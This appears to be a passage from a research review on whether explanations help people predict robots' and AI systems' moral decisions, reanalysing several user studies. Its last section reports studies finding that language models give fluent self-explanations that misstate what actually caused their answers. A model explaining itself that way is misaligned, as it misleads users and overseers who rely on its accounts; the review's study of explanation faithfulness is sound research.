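"Don't know" answers separate ignorance from error, but they complicate scoring. Love and colleagues offered one right answer, two wrong ones and "I don't know", and gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". Someone who guesses at random among the first three gets (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3 of a point on average, which is less than someone who knows just as little gets for choosing "I don't know". An explanation that made people more willing to guess without improving their understanding could therefore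 lower their scores. With a penalty of −1/2, guessing would average 0, the same as "I don't know". The alternative is to make everyone answer, as Hase and Bansal did, and then ask how sure they are.

Confidence matters because a person who is wrong but confident sees no reason to check on the robot. Researchers can sort the answers by stated confidence and see whether the more confident ones are right more often. If an explanation raises confidence equally in right and wrong answers, it hasn't helped people tell when to rely on their own predictions.

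Researchers should also decide before the experiment whose answers to leave out. Krarup and colleagues excluded people who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30, leaving 245 of 300 participants. A minimum time is risky when the groups read texts of different lengths, because it removes more hurried readers from the group with the shorter text. Attention checks unrelated to the explanation, which Warren and colleagues used, avoid this problem.

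If each person answers several questions, the answers are not independent, since someone who has misunderstood the principle will get many of them wrong. From the figures in their paper, Krarup and colleagues appear to have treated about 970 ratings from some 240 people as if each came from a different person, which makes differences look more certain than they are. Hase and Bansal estimated their uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new random samples of both people and cases from their data. They had more than 2,100 answers, but from only 32 students. Most of their estimates of how much an explanation helped had a margin of error of 8 to 12 percentage points.

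### How many people it takes

Suppose each person predicts one case, half of those without an explanation are right, and the explanation raises this to 65 per cent. The researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise (the power of the experiment) and accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

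where p₁ is 0.50, p₂ is 0.65 and p̄ is their average, 0.575. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent power. The result is (1.370 + 0.581)² / 0.0225, or about 170 people per group and 680 for all four groups. To compare two explanations with each other takes far more people if they differ less. Detecting a rise from 65 to 70 per cent takes nearly 1,400 per group.

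Groups in this field are usually much smaller. Love and colleagues had 30 or 31 people per group, Krarup and colleagues 37 to 44, Warren and colleagues 41 to 43, and Yang and colleagues 41 and 46. *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020), which covers 84 studies, found an average of 60 participants per study. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) observe in *Have I Got the Power?* that most papers at recent conferences on human-robot interaction did not report a power analysis, which calculates how many people a study needs.

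With 40 people per group and one question each, an experiment would detect the rise from 50 to 65 per cent only about 27 per cent of the time. If 20 of the 40 people without an explanation answered correctly, at least 29 of those with one would have to do so for the difference to be significant. That is a rise of more than 22 percentage points, so any significant result would exaggerate the true rise of 15. A non-significant result would provide little evidence either way. To argue that an explanation makes no important difference, researchers need a test that can rule out a difference of a stated size, such as the 10 percentage points that Baer and colleagues chose.

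Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because one person's answers tend to be correlated. If each person answers m questions and the correlation between their answers is r, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so each group needs 170 × 3.7 / 10, or about 63 people. If the answers were independent, 17 would be enough. Warren and colleagues asked 40 test questions and Yang and colleagues 89, so their groups are less inadequate than they appear when compared with 170. Love and colleagues asked each person only one question.

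## Whether people can learn a robot's moral principle from its explanation

Someone who has learned a robot's moral principle should be able to apply it to a case the robot hasn't discussed. Krarup and colleagues tested this with two versions of the trolley problem. People read a robot's verdict on the lever case, along with its explanation, and then predicted its verdict on the bridge case, in which the only way to save five people is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

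The researchers kept the answers of 245 people, in six groups that differed in the robot's principle (act-deontology, utilitarianism or do-no-harm) and in whether the explanation was contrastive. The robot judged what a man did at the lever. It gave the reasons the planning system derives: neither option is bad in itself (act-deontology), saving five lives is better than saving one (utilitarianism), or pulling the lever causes one death while leaving it alone doesn't cause the other five (do-no-harm).

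Contrastive explanations, unlike non-contrastive ones, compared the man's two options. Participants then rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four verdicts on the bridge case.

### What the ratings showed

The verdicts people thought likely depended strongly on which principle the robot had explained (F(6, 944) = 33.45, p < 0.0001). F compares the variation a factor accounts for with the variation that remains among people in the same group, and would be close to 1 if the principle had made no difference.

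By these figures, the principle accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in ratings, leaving aside the study's other factors. The rest is variation among people who read the same kind of explanation and rated the same verdict. Some of it may only reflect how people use rating scales, but people may also have disagreed a good deal about what the robot would decide.

The number 944 fits an analysis that treated each person's four ratings as independent. The group sizes in the paper add up to 242 people, not 245, and four ratings from each make 968. Subtracting one for each of the 24 averages (six groups times four verdicts) leaves 944. Treating the ratings as independent is a mistake, but it matters little for the main result. In the worst case, where each person's four ratings always add up to the same total, correcting it would reduce F by about a quarter, to 25, which is still far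 more than chance would produce.

Contrastive explanations did not do significantly better than non-contrastive ones. The comparisons that came nearest had p-values of 0.065 and 0.07. If the researchers compared the two formats for every verdict under every principle, they made 12 comparisons, and chance alone would bring at least two of those to 0.07 or below about one time in five. (Some of the values that the paper labels F in these comparisons are negative, which is impossible for F, so they are probably values of the related statistic t.)

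### What a right answer on the bridge shows

Krarup and colleagues conclude that the explanations help people understand the robot's principle. But no group read the robot's verdict on the lever case without a reason, so people may have assumed that the robot would judge the bridge case the same way.

| Principle | Verdict on the lever | Right answer on the bridge | How to get it right without the reason |
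|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Pull | Push | Repeat the lever verdict, or approve of pushing |
| Do-no-harm | Don't pull | Don't push | Repeat the lever verdict, or disapprove of pushing |
| Act-deontology | Either | Don't push | Disapprove of pushing |

If everyone had just repeated the lever verdict, the ratings would still have differed sharply between the three principles, and F would have been large. So the main result doesn't show whether people learned the principles or only learned whether this robot approves of sacrificing one person for five.

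The deontological robot is a better test, because a reader who simply repeats its verdict on the lever case gets the bridge case wrong. She learns from its explanation that pulling a lever isn't bad in itself, but has to work out for herself that pushing a man off a bridge is. That depends on the moral valuation, which the designers chose. She might reason that shoving someone is only a movement, like pulling a lever, and that the death that follows is the bad part. She would then wrongly expect the robot to permit both pushing and not pushing, although she had applied the principle correctly.

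Another reader might get the right answer only because he finds pushing repugnant and expects the robot to judge it the same way. Krarup and colleagues told participants to set their own morality aside, but answers to the bridge case can't show whether they did. About half of the volunteers in Awad and colleagues' survey rejected the push, so many people could have predicted the deontological verdict from their own views. A reader who took "bad in itself" to mean "harmful" would also answer correctly, since the do-no-harm principle forbids the push too.

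Finally, the robot only judged someone else's actions, and people may think a robot holds itself to stricter rules than it applies to humans. This hardly matters for a robot that advises a railway conductor, who wants to know what it will approve, but it does matter for a driverless car, because pedestrians need to know what the car itself will do.

### Why the comparison may not have helped

In the lever case, the man has only two options, so readers of a non-contrastive explanation could easily fill in the other one. Understanding the utilitarian reason, that saving five lives is better than saving one, also requires thinking about both outcomes.

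The comparison adds more for the do-no-harm robot. A reader told only that pulling the lever is impermissible because it causes a death may wonder why the other five deaths don't count. The contrastive explanation adds that leaving the lever alone doesn't cause them. But readers don't need this information to predict that the robot will forbid pushing the man in the bridge case. They only need to know that pushing him causes his death.

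A different test case could have revealed the benefit. Suppose the side track is empty, so the man at the lever could save all five people without harming anyone, but he does nothing. The do-no-harm robot would judge this permissible because he didn't cause their deaths. Someone who had read the contrastive explanation could work this out, but someone who had read only that pulling the lever causes a death might well expect the robot to condemn him.

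The groups were also small, with about 40 people in each, so the study could reliably detect only a difference of at least 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a change of wording. Contrastive explanations may still help somewhat, even on the bridge case.

### The nearest other experiments

Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the web found no other experiment, apart from work on language models, in which people read a machine's explanations, counterfactual or otherwise, and then predicted its moral decisions. Several similar studies measured something else.

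*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one. One rule forbids it from leaving the shop with anything it hasn't bought, and another requires it to leave with as much as possible. The rule against stealing has a higher priority, so no number of extra items can make up for a theft. The robot buys the glasses and leaves.

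If the user asks why the robot didn't bring everything, a program works out what would have happened if it had, and compares the rules broken in each case. The robot answers that it could have brought everything, "but that would have broken more important rules". If the user asks for details, it adds that it would have had to leave with glasses it hadn't paid for, which is worse than leaving without the watch. The robot can also admit that a choice was arbitrary. When asked why it bought the glasses, it replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking a more important rule, by buying the watch instead.

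In an evaluation, 89 people judged transcripts of such conversations. They rated the full method higher than simpler variants on how intelligible the robot was, on their mental model of it, and on their trust that it would follow norms in a principled way. The ratings did not measure whether people could predict what the robot would do on its next shopping trip.

A prediction test would have been worthwhile, because a user could accept all these answers and still misunderstand the robot. If the robot could carry ten purchases home only by stealing a bag, it would leave them behind, because its rule against stealing takes priority. A robot that merely counted a theft as twice as bad as a missing item would steal the bag, because ten missing items would be worse than one theft. Yet this second robot would also have bought the glasses and left the watch, and could have given the same reasons.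 The user would need to know that the more important rule can never be outweighed, which the word "important" doesn't make clear.

*When Robots Say No* (2025) presented 54 people, most of them aged 18 to 24, with ten short scenarios in which a human gives a robot an unsafe command. The robot either obeyed, refused out of concern that someone would be harmed, or refused and proposed a safer alternative. Participants rated its response for appropriateness, safety, trust, empathy, blame and perceived risk.

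The researchers chose the robot's response to each of the ten scenarios at random, so a participant might read about a robot that refused one dangerous command and obeyed the next. This is a sensible way to compare reactions to the three responses, but it left participants no consistent rule to learn. Adding a prediction test, by asking what the robot would do in an eleventh scenario, would therefore not have worked.

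Stellmach and Lindner, in *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, showed 80 people a video of a robot that explained a moral dilemma and its decision, expressing either certainty or uncertainty about that decision. Participants rated how much blame the robot deserved, how wrong its action was and what impression it made on them. They did not predict further decisions. Expressed uncertainty could well affect such predictions, because if a robot says it found a case difficult, a careful listener should be less sure what it will do when the details change.

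The abstract of this study reports results for people who did not already know the dilemma. Prior knowledge also matters in prediction tests. Someone who has read about the trolley problem may know that the bridge case is meant to separate utilitarians from deontologists, and may give the textbook answer as soon as the robot mentions saving the greater number. That would be a real prediction, but most of the understanding behind it would come from the textbook.

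### Counterfactual explanations in a choice about lives

The closest experiments with counterfactual explanations tested persuasion. *Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026) reviews a series in which people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Programme A would save 200 people for certain. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose A when the options mention lives saved, but B when the same options mention deaths.

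After participants had made the usual choice, an AI system recommended the opposite. About a fifth to a quarter of them switched, compared with about half when a human expert recommended it. When the AI added that the outcome in previous cases would have been worse with the other programme, between a third and nearly a half switched. The matching causal explanation, that the outcome in previous cases was good because of the programme chosen, didn't seem to have this effect. *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* (Dai, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the same university, reports five experiments that appear to belong to this series.

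These results show that a counterfactual can change what people decide when lives are at stake, but not that anyone understood the AI better. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so a preference for B can't come from the expected number of survivors alone. The explanation refers to how earlier cases turned out, but not to how the AI weighs a certain rescue against a chance of saving everyone. A participant who had accepted the AI's advice therefore couldn't tell whether it would still recommend B if programme A saved 250 people instead of 200.

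### What a counterfactual could teach about each principle

Although nobody seems to have run the lever-to-bridge experiment with counterfactual explanations, we can work out from the formulae what such explanations would contain.

A reader would learn from the utilitarian robot's counterfactual about six people on the side track that the number of people at risk can reverse the verdict, which the lever verdict alone doesn't show. She should then expect the robot to favour pushing one man off the bridge to save five people on the track.

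The do-no-harm robot could explain that it would have permitted pulling the lever if the side track had been empty. A reader would learn that the one death ruled out pulling the lever, but not that it would have done so however many people were on the main track. A robot that counted a death someone causes as ten times worse than a death someone allows could give the same explanation. Both robots would forbid pushing one man to save five, but only the second would permit it to save eleven. An "even if" sentence would help more, such as "Even if there had been a thousand people on the main track, I would have forbidden pulling the lever."

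The deontological robot is the most awkward case. Its verdict doesn't depend on how many people are on either track, so a program that varied those numbers would find no counterfactual and would have to change the action instead. The robot could then explain that it would have forbidden the man to save the five if he had needed to push someone off a bridge rather than pull a lever. This would give readers the fact they were missing in the original study, that the designers class pushing as bad, but it would also tell them the answer to the bridge case.

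The researchers would then need a new test case, such as pushing someone out of the trolley's path when he would otherwise die and the push wouldn't hurt him. The deontological robot forbids even this push if the designers class every push as bad. The utilitarian robot requires it, and the do-no-harm robot permits either pushing or standing by.

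## Whether counterfactual explanations improve prediction and causal reasoning

In the experiments in this section, researchers tested explanations of a drink-driving app, an insulin adviser, a robot that greeted visitors, car crashes, salary predictions and manoeuvres in traffic. None of the experiments concerned a moral decision, but they are still the most direct evidence on whether people learn more from hearing what would have changed a machine's decision than from hearing what led to it.

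There is less evidence about whether counterfactual explanations help users than their popularity would suggest. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on these explanations, which found that 21 per cent included any test with users and only about 7 per cent tested specific properties of the method they proposed.

### Predicting an app's verdicts

In Warren and colleagues' own experiment, a drink-driving app based its verdicts on people's weight and gender, how much they had drunk, how long they had been drinking and whether they had eaten. Each of the 127 participants first guessed the app's verdict on 40 people. After each guess they saw the verdict with a counterfactual explanation, a causal explanation or a bare description, depending on their group. They then guessed the verdicts on 40 new people without feedback. Participants made every guess without having seen the verdict,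 so both halves tested prediction, and the results below combine them. The last two columns give the average totals on two rating scales.

| Group | Right predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People who read counterfactual explanations did 4.6 percentage points better than people who read descriptions (p = 0.003), which is fewer than two extra right answers in 40. The causal group scored in between and did not differ significantly from either. The ratings differed much more. People were clearly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, and trusted the app more. Causal explanations were rated below bare descriptions, though that difference could be due to chance.

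The counterfactual explanations also contained two numbers (for example, 3 units instead of 4), while the causal ones contained only one. Even if the small advantage of counterfactual explanations were real, it might come from the extra number rather than the counterfactual form.

Psychologists at Trinity College Dublin later ran four experiments, with 720 people, in which neither kind of explanation gave a number. Some participants read that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more, and others that she was under the limit because she drank little. To find out whether explanations work differently when people have no prior knowledge to draw on, the psychologists showed half of the participants a different app, which judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. It was the drink-driving app with new labels, so that units of alcohol became a pH value, for example.

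Participants studied 16 cases with explanations, rated how helpful each explanation was, and then judged 16 new cases. In two experiments, they predicted what the app would decide. In the other two, they imagined that the details were their own and said whether they would be willing to drive or to handle the chemical. The researchers counted an answer as accurate if it agreed with the app. In experiments 3 and 4, they reversed all the app's verdicts and explanations.

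| Experiment | People | App's verdicts | Task | Accuracy, alcohol | Accuracy, chemicals | More accurate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | Correct | Predict the app | 66% | 56% | Neither |
| 2 | 173 | Correct | Decide for oneself | 63% | 57% | Counterfactual |
| 3 | 184 | Reversed | Predict the app | 42% | 52% | Neither |
| 4 | 186 | Reversed | Decide for oneself | 43% | 53% | Neither |

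In experiment 1, people rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones but predicted the app's verdicts no better after reading them. Based on the published statistics, the true difference in accuracy is unlikely to be more than about 5 percentage points in either direction. The 2.2-point difference that Warren and colleagues found is within that range, so people probably learn at most slightly more from a counterfactual explanation of this sort than from a causal one.

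Experiment 1 can't show whether either kind of explanation helped, because every participant received one. Participants who saw the chemical app got about nine of 16 cases right, compared with the eight expected from guessing. Those who saw the alcohol app did better, but this may be because they already knew something about drinking. The cases were also hard, since the researchers had chosen people whose blood alcohol was close to the limit.

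### Deciding for oneself

Counterfactual explanations led to more accurate answers in only one of the four experiments, Experiment 2. People who had read them agreed with the app about 3.5 percentage points more often than people who had read causal explanations (p = 0.03). The researchers suggest that counterfactuals are more useful for making one's own decisions than for predicting other people's, because people usually use them to plan what to do next time.

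The average combines two opposite effects. In cases the app would have classified as safe for driving or handling the chemical, the counterfactual group was about 15 points more accurate than the causal group. In cases it would have classified as unsafe, the counterfactual group was about 8 points less accurate. The researchers attribute this to people paying more attention to a sentence that includes the bad outcome. That outcome appears in counterfactual explanations when somebody was under the limit ("would have been over if ...") and in causal explanations when somebody was over it.

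The counterfactual group's gain may have come partly from being less cautious. The group was more willing to go ahead in both safe and unsafe cases. Participants in general were too cautious, making more mistakes about safe cases than unsafe ones, so less caution would have raised their overall score even if they had learned nothing more about the app. The figures don't show how much of the gain came from this. It matters a good deal for a drink-driving app, because driving when over the limit is a worse mistake than taking a taxi when under it.

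The advantage also disappeared in experiment 4, where people again decided for themselves but the app was always wrong.

### When people already think they know the answer

The reversed app in experiment 3 is the closest thing in these studies to a machine with unfamiliar values. It followed a consistent rule, and its explanations described that rule accurately. For example, an explanation might be that somebody was under the limit because he drank on an empty stomach. Participants saw 16 such cases and then predicted the app's next verdicts.

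People predicted the alcohol app's answers correctly only 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. They kept predicting what the verdict ought to be. In experiment 1, people gave the factually correct answer 66 per cent of the time. In experiment 3, after 16 examples of an app that always gave the opposite answer, people still gave the factually correct one 58 per cent of the time. They were also more confident than the people who saw the chemical app, although their predictions were worse.

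The participants rated the explanations of the reversed alcohol app as much less helpful than those of the reversed chemical app, so they did notice that something was wrong. Perhaps they took the earlier verdicts for malfunctions and assumed that the app was still meant to give the right answer. Neither causal nor counterfactual explanations led them to set aside what they knew and predict from the app's rule. They had no such knowledge to set aside with the chemical app, but they scored 52 per cent, so they hadn't learned the rule there either.

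### A robot, an insulin adviser and a crash

Love and colleagues tested explanations on people who had just met the machine, a greeting robot in a university entrance hall. Passers-by who approached the robot saw a photograph of the moment when it had last chosen whom to address. The photograph came with a description of the choice, a reason for it, or a reason followed by a counterfactual. Participants then imagined that a man called Bob had joined the scene and predicted what the robot would do.

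The 92 participants had a mean score of 0.06 with a description, 0.23 with a reason and 0.03 when the robot added a counterfactual, on a scale from −1 (wrong) to 1 (right). Love and colleagues conclude that reasons help and that adding a counterfactual cancels the benefit. They report both differences as statistically significant.

The printed means don't support this. Scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.9, and the groups were small. An ordinary comparison of the means suggests that differences this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. According to the paper, the counterfactual accounts for 10 per cent of the variation between the second and third groups, but the printed means and standard deviations imply about 1 per cent. The experiment's setting is valuable because the robot generated the explanations on the spot from real decisions about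 real people. But the results are equally weak evidence for the claims that counterfactuals do harm and that reasons help.

Love and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by van der Waa and colleagues as support for their result, and Warren and colleagues also summarise it. People used a simulated app that advised on insulin doses and explained its advice with either a contrastive rule, which is similar in form to a counterfactual, or a contrasting example. Neither kind of explanation made people better at predicting the app's advice than those who got no explanation. People who read the rules still felt they understood the app better, and they were better at naming the factor that decided a particular case, but they also tended to follow the advice when it was wrong.

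Naming the decisive factor is a form of causal reasoning, and this result suggests that people can improve at it without improving at prediction. The two tasks require different knowledge. Someone may know that the app raised a dose because of a large meal without knowing how large a meal must be for the app to raise the dose, or what the app would do if the person had also exercised.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, tested another kind of causal reasoning, working out after an accident what should have gone differently. Their program searches the last few actions of a simulated car that has crashed for changes that would have prevented the crash. They showed ten crashes to 60 people. They told one group which action the car should have changed and what it should have done instead, and told the other group only which action to change. Everyone then saw nine new crashes without explanations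 and tried to identify and correct the mistake in each.

The group with the full counterfactual identified the right action in 42.59 per cent of cases and the other group in 42.22 per cent. If the groups were equally large, that is 115 right answers against 114. The counterfactual group found a successful correction in 17.03 per cent of cases and the other group in 18.5 per cent, although only the counterfactual group had seen examples of these. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that the task, which involved following several vehicles over a chain of actions, was too complex for people to learn from ten examples. Every group received some explanation, so the results don't establish whether either kind helped.

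The counterfactual group still rated its explanations as more useful, more detailed and easier to act on, and reported more confidence in its understanding of the car. These differences are less certain than they look because Gajcin and Dusparic used one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the expected direction. In two-sided tests, only the difference in detail would remain significant, which is unsurprising because the counterfactual explanations contained more detail.

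Gajcin and Dusparic compare the extra confidence with the results of the Trinity experiments, which they cite as evidence that counterfactuals create false confidence. The experiments don't quite show this, because in all four, people were equally confident in their answers whichever kind of explanation they had read. When the app was correct, counterfactuals instead raised people's opinion of the explanations.

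### Mistaking the machine's reasons for causes in the world

An explanation can give people a false belief about the world even when what it teaches them about a machine is true. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend called Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors. Some, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise a salary. Others, such as renting a penthouse, are more likely to result from a high salary, and some, such as having a plant in the office, seem irrelevant.

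One group only answered questions about these factors. A second group learned that an AI system used these factors to predict salaries and that it predicted less than £30,000 for Tom. A third group also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the AI would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

Participants answered one question about correlation, whether they would expect people with an office plant to earn more, and one about causation, whether they would recommend that Tom get a plant in the hope of raising his salary. Those who saw counterfactual explanations were more inclined to recommend the plant than people in either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). But they did not expect a stronger link between plants and salaries than people who saw only the AI's prediction. So the explanations strengthened people's belief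 that the factors raise salaries without strengthening their belief that the factors predict who earns more.

The effect was small overall and came from the factors that people would otherwise have dismissed. There was no effect for the advanced degree or for the choice between public and private employment, which people thought worth recommending anyway.

The counterfactuals were true of the imaginary AI. A system trained on past records may well predict a higher salary for someone who rents a penthouse, because well-paid people rent penthouses. Someone who understood this system perfectly could predict its output and would still advise Tom not to rent a penthouse in the hope of earning more. The mistake is to read "the AI would have predicted more" as "Tom would have earned more", and the counterfactual wording makes this mistake easy to make.

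Causal wording might make it just as easy. Tešić and Hahn had no group that read "because Tom has no office plant", so their experiment doesn't show that counterfactuals are worse than causal explanations in this respect. Some participants may also have treated the explanation as expert advice and passed it on without forming a view about what causes what.

A second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the first but warned half of the participants that AI systems learn correlations and that a factor correlated with a high salary need not cause it. In the group with counterfactuals, the warning added that the explanations were also only about correlations. The distortion appeared again in people who were not warned. People who had read both counterfactuals and the warning made weaker recommendations (p = 0.01), no longer significantly different from those of people who had seen only the prediction.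 Their expectations about who earns more did not change significantly, so the warning seems to have corrected the causal belief without making people doubt everything else about the AI.

That is encouraging, but the participants saw the warning at the beginning and again before the questions about each factor. A user who dismisses a single notice on the first day may benefit less.

### What people prefer to hear

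People rated counterfactual explanations best in the studies of apps, but not in a study of traffic. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) showed 54 people short animations of a car in traffic. They asked them to explain why the car acted as it did to reach its goal (purpose), how the situation had influenced it (mechanism), and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently (counterfactual). Another 382 people then rated the quality of 986 of these explanations on a scale from 1 to 5, which combined how satisfying, complete and detailed they were.

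Explanations by purpose scored 0.09 higher than counterfactual ones (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13), but explanations by mechanism scored 0.10 higher. Asking writers for a purpose therefore had no advantage over asking them for a mechanism. Whatever the writers had been asked for, though, raters preferred explanations that they thought referred to the car's goals or intentions, which is a better argument for purpose. Perceived reference to goals or intentions predicted quality better than any other feature the researchers measured, and equally well whether the writers believed that the car had a human driver or drove itself.

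The counterfactual writers were at a disadvantage because they were asked to describe changes to the scene, while the raters judged their answers as explanations of why the car had behaved as it did. The writers were also told that the car's new actions needn't be good ones. One writer, explaining a car that had stopped at a crossing, wrote that it could have kept going and perhaps hit the pedestrians. This answer roughly followed the instructions but hardly explained why the car stopped, and it was rated 2.13 out of 5.

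Gyevnar and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of "if" sentence. One changes the situation, as in "If there had been no pedestrians, the car wouldn't have stopped." The other changes the action, as in "If the car hadn't stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians," and so shows the purpose of stopping. Only the first is counterfactual in the sense used here, while the second is contrastive. They asked for the first kind in their instructions, so the lower ratings aren't evidence against the second.

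None of the raters had to predict what a car would do. Gyevnar and colleagues cite the Trinity experiments to support their claim that counterfactual explanations improve prediction, but those experiments found no predictive advantage for counterfactual over causal explanations and included no group without an explanation.

The user study of CEMA, the system that explains a self-driving car's decisions by simulating other ways the traffic could have developed, also measured only opinions. Gyevnar and colleagues had 200 people rate CEMA's explanations and the best ones written by human volunteers. CEMA's did at least as well, and when the researchers didn't say which ones were CEMA's, the human explanations scored 0.22 points lower on a five-point scale. People who answered a questionnaire about trust in self-driving cars after reading the explanations reported slightly more trust than people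 who answered it before.

Everyone read both CEMA's and the volunteers' explanations, so we can't attribute the rise in trust to CEMA alone. People who gave CEMA's explanations high ratings trusted self-driving cars more, but they may have rated the explanations highly because they already trusted such cars. CEMA's answers were mostly about causes and purposes, so the study provides little evidence about counterfactuals. It mainly confirms that a program can write explanations that people like.

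### Why the results are mixed

One proposed reason is that counterfactuals take more mental effort. To understand "he would have been over the limit if he had drunk more", people have to think about both what happened and what didn't, whereas a causal sentence initially brings to mind only what happened. Eye-tracking research that Warren and colleagues cite supports this, since listeners look at several pictures when they hear a counterfactual but only one when they hear a causal statement. Love and colleagues suggest that this extra effort may have confused their participants.

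The mental effort seems real, but it doesn't explain the results well. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people who read 40 counterfactuals in a row predicted slightly better than people who read 40 causal explanations. If the effort interfered with learning, they should have predicted worse. Mental load could matter more in a crowded hall, where someone reads two sentences once and then answers a question about an imaginary stranger. Love and colleagues propose measuring confusion and mental load directly, which would test this better than further comparisons of accuracy.

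A second possibility is that people infer the counterfactual without being told it. The app had two verdicts, "over" and "under", so anyone who reads that Zoe was under the limit because she drank little can work out that drinking more could have put her over it. This fits the Trinity results, where the two explanations gave nearly the same information and led to nearly the same accuracy. The same may have happened in the lever-to-bridge study. If this is the reason, counterfactuals should help more when a machine has many possible actions, or when the counterfactuals give a threshold that readers couldn't guess.

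The experiment with the robot in the hall is evidence against this. The robot could address any of several people, and its counterfactuals named the person it would have chosen instead. Readers could not have inferred who that was from the reason alone, yet they did no better. However, each participant answered only one question, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit.

Love and colleagues also suggest that counterfactuals give a false impression of what the robot wants. They found that participants tended to make more mistakes when there was more than one person in the picture, but the tendency was not significant (p = 0.08), and a crowded scene is harder to predict anyway. The traffic study makes the suggestion more plausible. When Gyevnar and colleagues asked people only to describe what a car did, 38 per cent of the descriptions mentioned its aims. People who readily attribute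 aims to a car may well see one in "I would have talked to Person C". It would be easy to ask participants what they thought the robot wanted, but nobody has done so.

None of these reasons explains why accuracy was so low in every group. A more likely cause is that each explanation mentioned only one of the five factors the app combined. Learning that one man would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4 helps little in predicting the verdict on a lighter woman who drank more slowly and had eaten. Causal and counterfactual explanations share this weakness, which may have hidden any difference between them.

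In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people got better with practice at cases that depended on gender or on whether the person had a full stomach, which have only two values, but not at cases that depended on weight, drinking time or the amount drunk. This happened whichever explanation they read, so the difference seems to come from how hard the rule was to learn and not from how the explanation was worded.

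### What carries over to moral decisions

People can find an explanation helpful without learning from it, and this is probably also true of explanations for machines' ethical decisions. It happened with explanations about alcohol, chemicals, insulin and car crashes, and it doesn't seem to depend on the subject. If people say that a care robot's counterfactual explanations are helpful, that is no reason to think they can predict which patient it will attend to next.

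It is harder to infer from these studies whether counterfactuals teach people more about a moral rule than causal explanations do, because some moral rules resemble the drink-driving app more than others. A do-no-harm robot's decision depends on yes-or-no facts, such as whether its action causes a death, and one or two well-chosen counterfactuals might be enough to teach people its rule. A robot that weighs numbers of people against their chances of survival is more like the app, and explanations that mention one factor at a time will probably not be enough for people to predict its decisions reliably.

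The reversed app gives the most reason for concern. People who knew about alcohol kept predicting the correct verdict, even though the app never gave it. Many people are at least as sure that pushing a man off a bridge is wrong as they are that drinking on an empty stomach is worse, so they may also expect a utilitarian robot to agree with them, however often it explains itself. The cases differ, though, because an app that gets blood alcohol wrong is broken, whereas a robot with another moral principle may be working as its designers intended, and people know that moral views differ. In the lever-to-bridge study, participants did expect different verdicts from robots that had explained different principles. Researchers could test how strongly people expect robots to share their moral views by using cases where people feel strongly and the robot disagrees.

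Any benefit of counterfactuals is also likely to be small. If each person judged only one dilemma, researchers would need about 1,760 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 4.6 percentage points, the size Warren and colleagues found.

Tešić and Hahn's finding suggests a risk specific to moral explanations. Suppose a hospital robot explains, accurately, that it would have gone to another patient first if she had been under 70. If people infer "Tom would have earned more" from "the AI would have predicted more", a nurse might infer from the robot's explanation that the patient would have deserved to go first if she had been under 70. The explanation could come with a warning that it describes the robot's rule and not what is right, but no one appears to have tested whether people make this moral inference or whether such a warning would prevent it.

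## Explanations that language models give of their own decisions

A planning system derives its verdict and its reasons from the same formula, so the reasons are faithful to the verdict by construction. A language model has no such formula. It generates its decision as text, and if someone asks why, it generates more text. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats the decision and the explanation as separate outputs. The decision depends on the prompt and on unseen influences, such as the training data and chance. The explanation depends on the prompt, the decision and unseen influences of its own. Nothing in this process ensures that the explanation mentions what produced the decision, however fluent or morally persuasive it is. The same problem arises when a robot takes its decisions from a language model.

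To test whether a model's explanation was accurate, researchers used to plant a cue that pushed the model towards a particular answer, then check whether the explanation mentioned the cue. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recounts that work from 2023 found fluent explanations that misstated the causes of answers, and that reasoning models still gave misleading explanations in 2025. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that newer models seldom follow such cues, so these tests now reveal little about whether their explanations are accurate.

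A model can explain its answer afterwards (a post-hoc explanation) or reason step by step before answering (a chain of thought). In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that chains of thought were not much better than post-hoc explanations for predicting what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would answer next. They had expected chains of thought to be more faithful, because the answer can depend on reasoning that precedes it. For the Qwen 3 models that Mayne and colleagues tested, reasoning traces averaging 722 words helped prediction less than 135-word explanations written for the user.

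### Checking an explanation against the next answer

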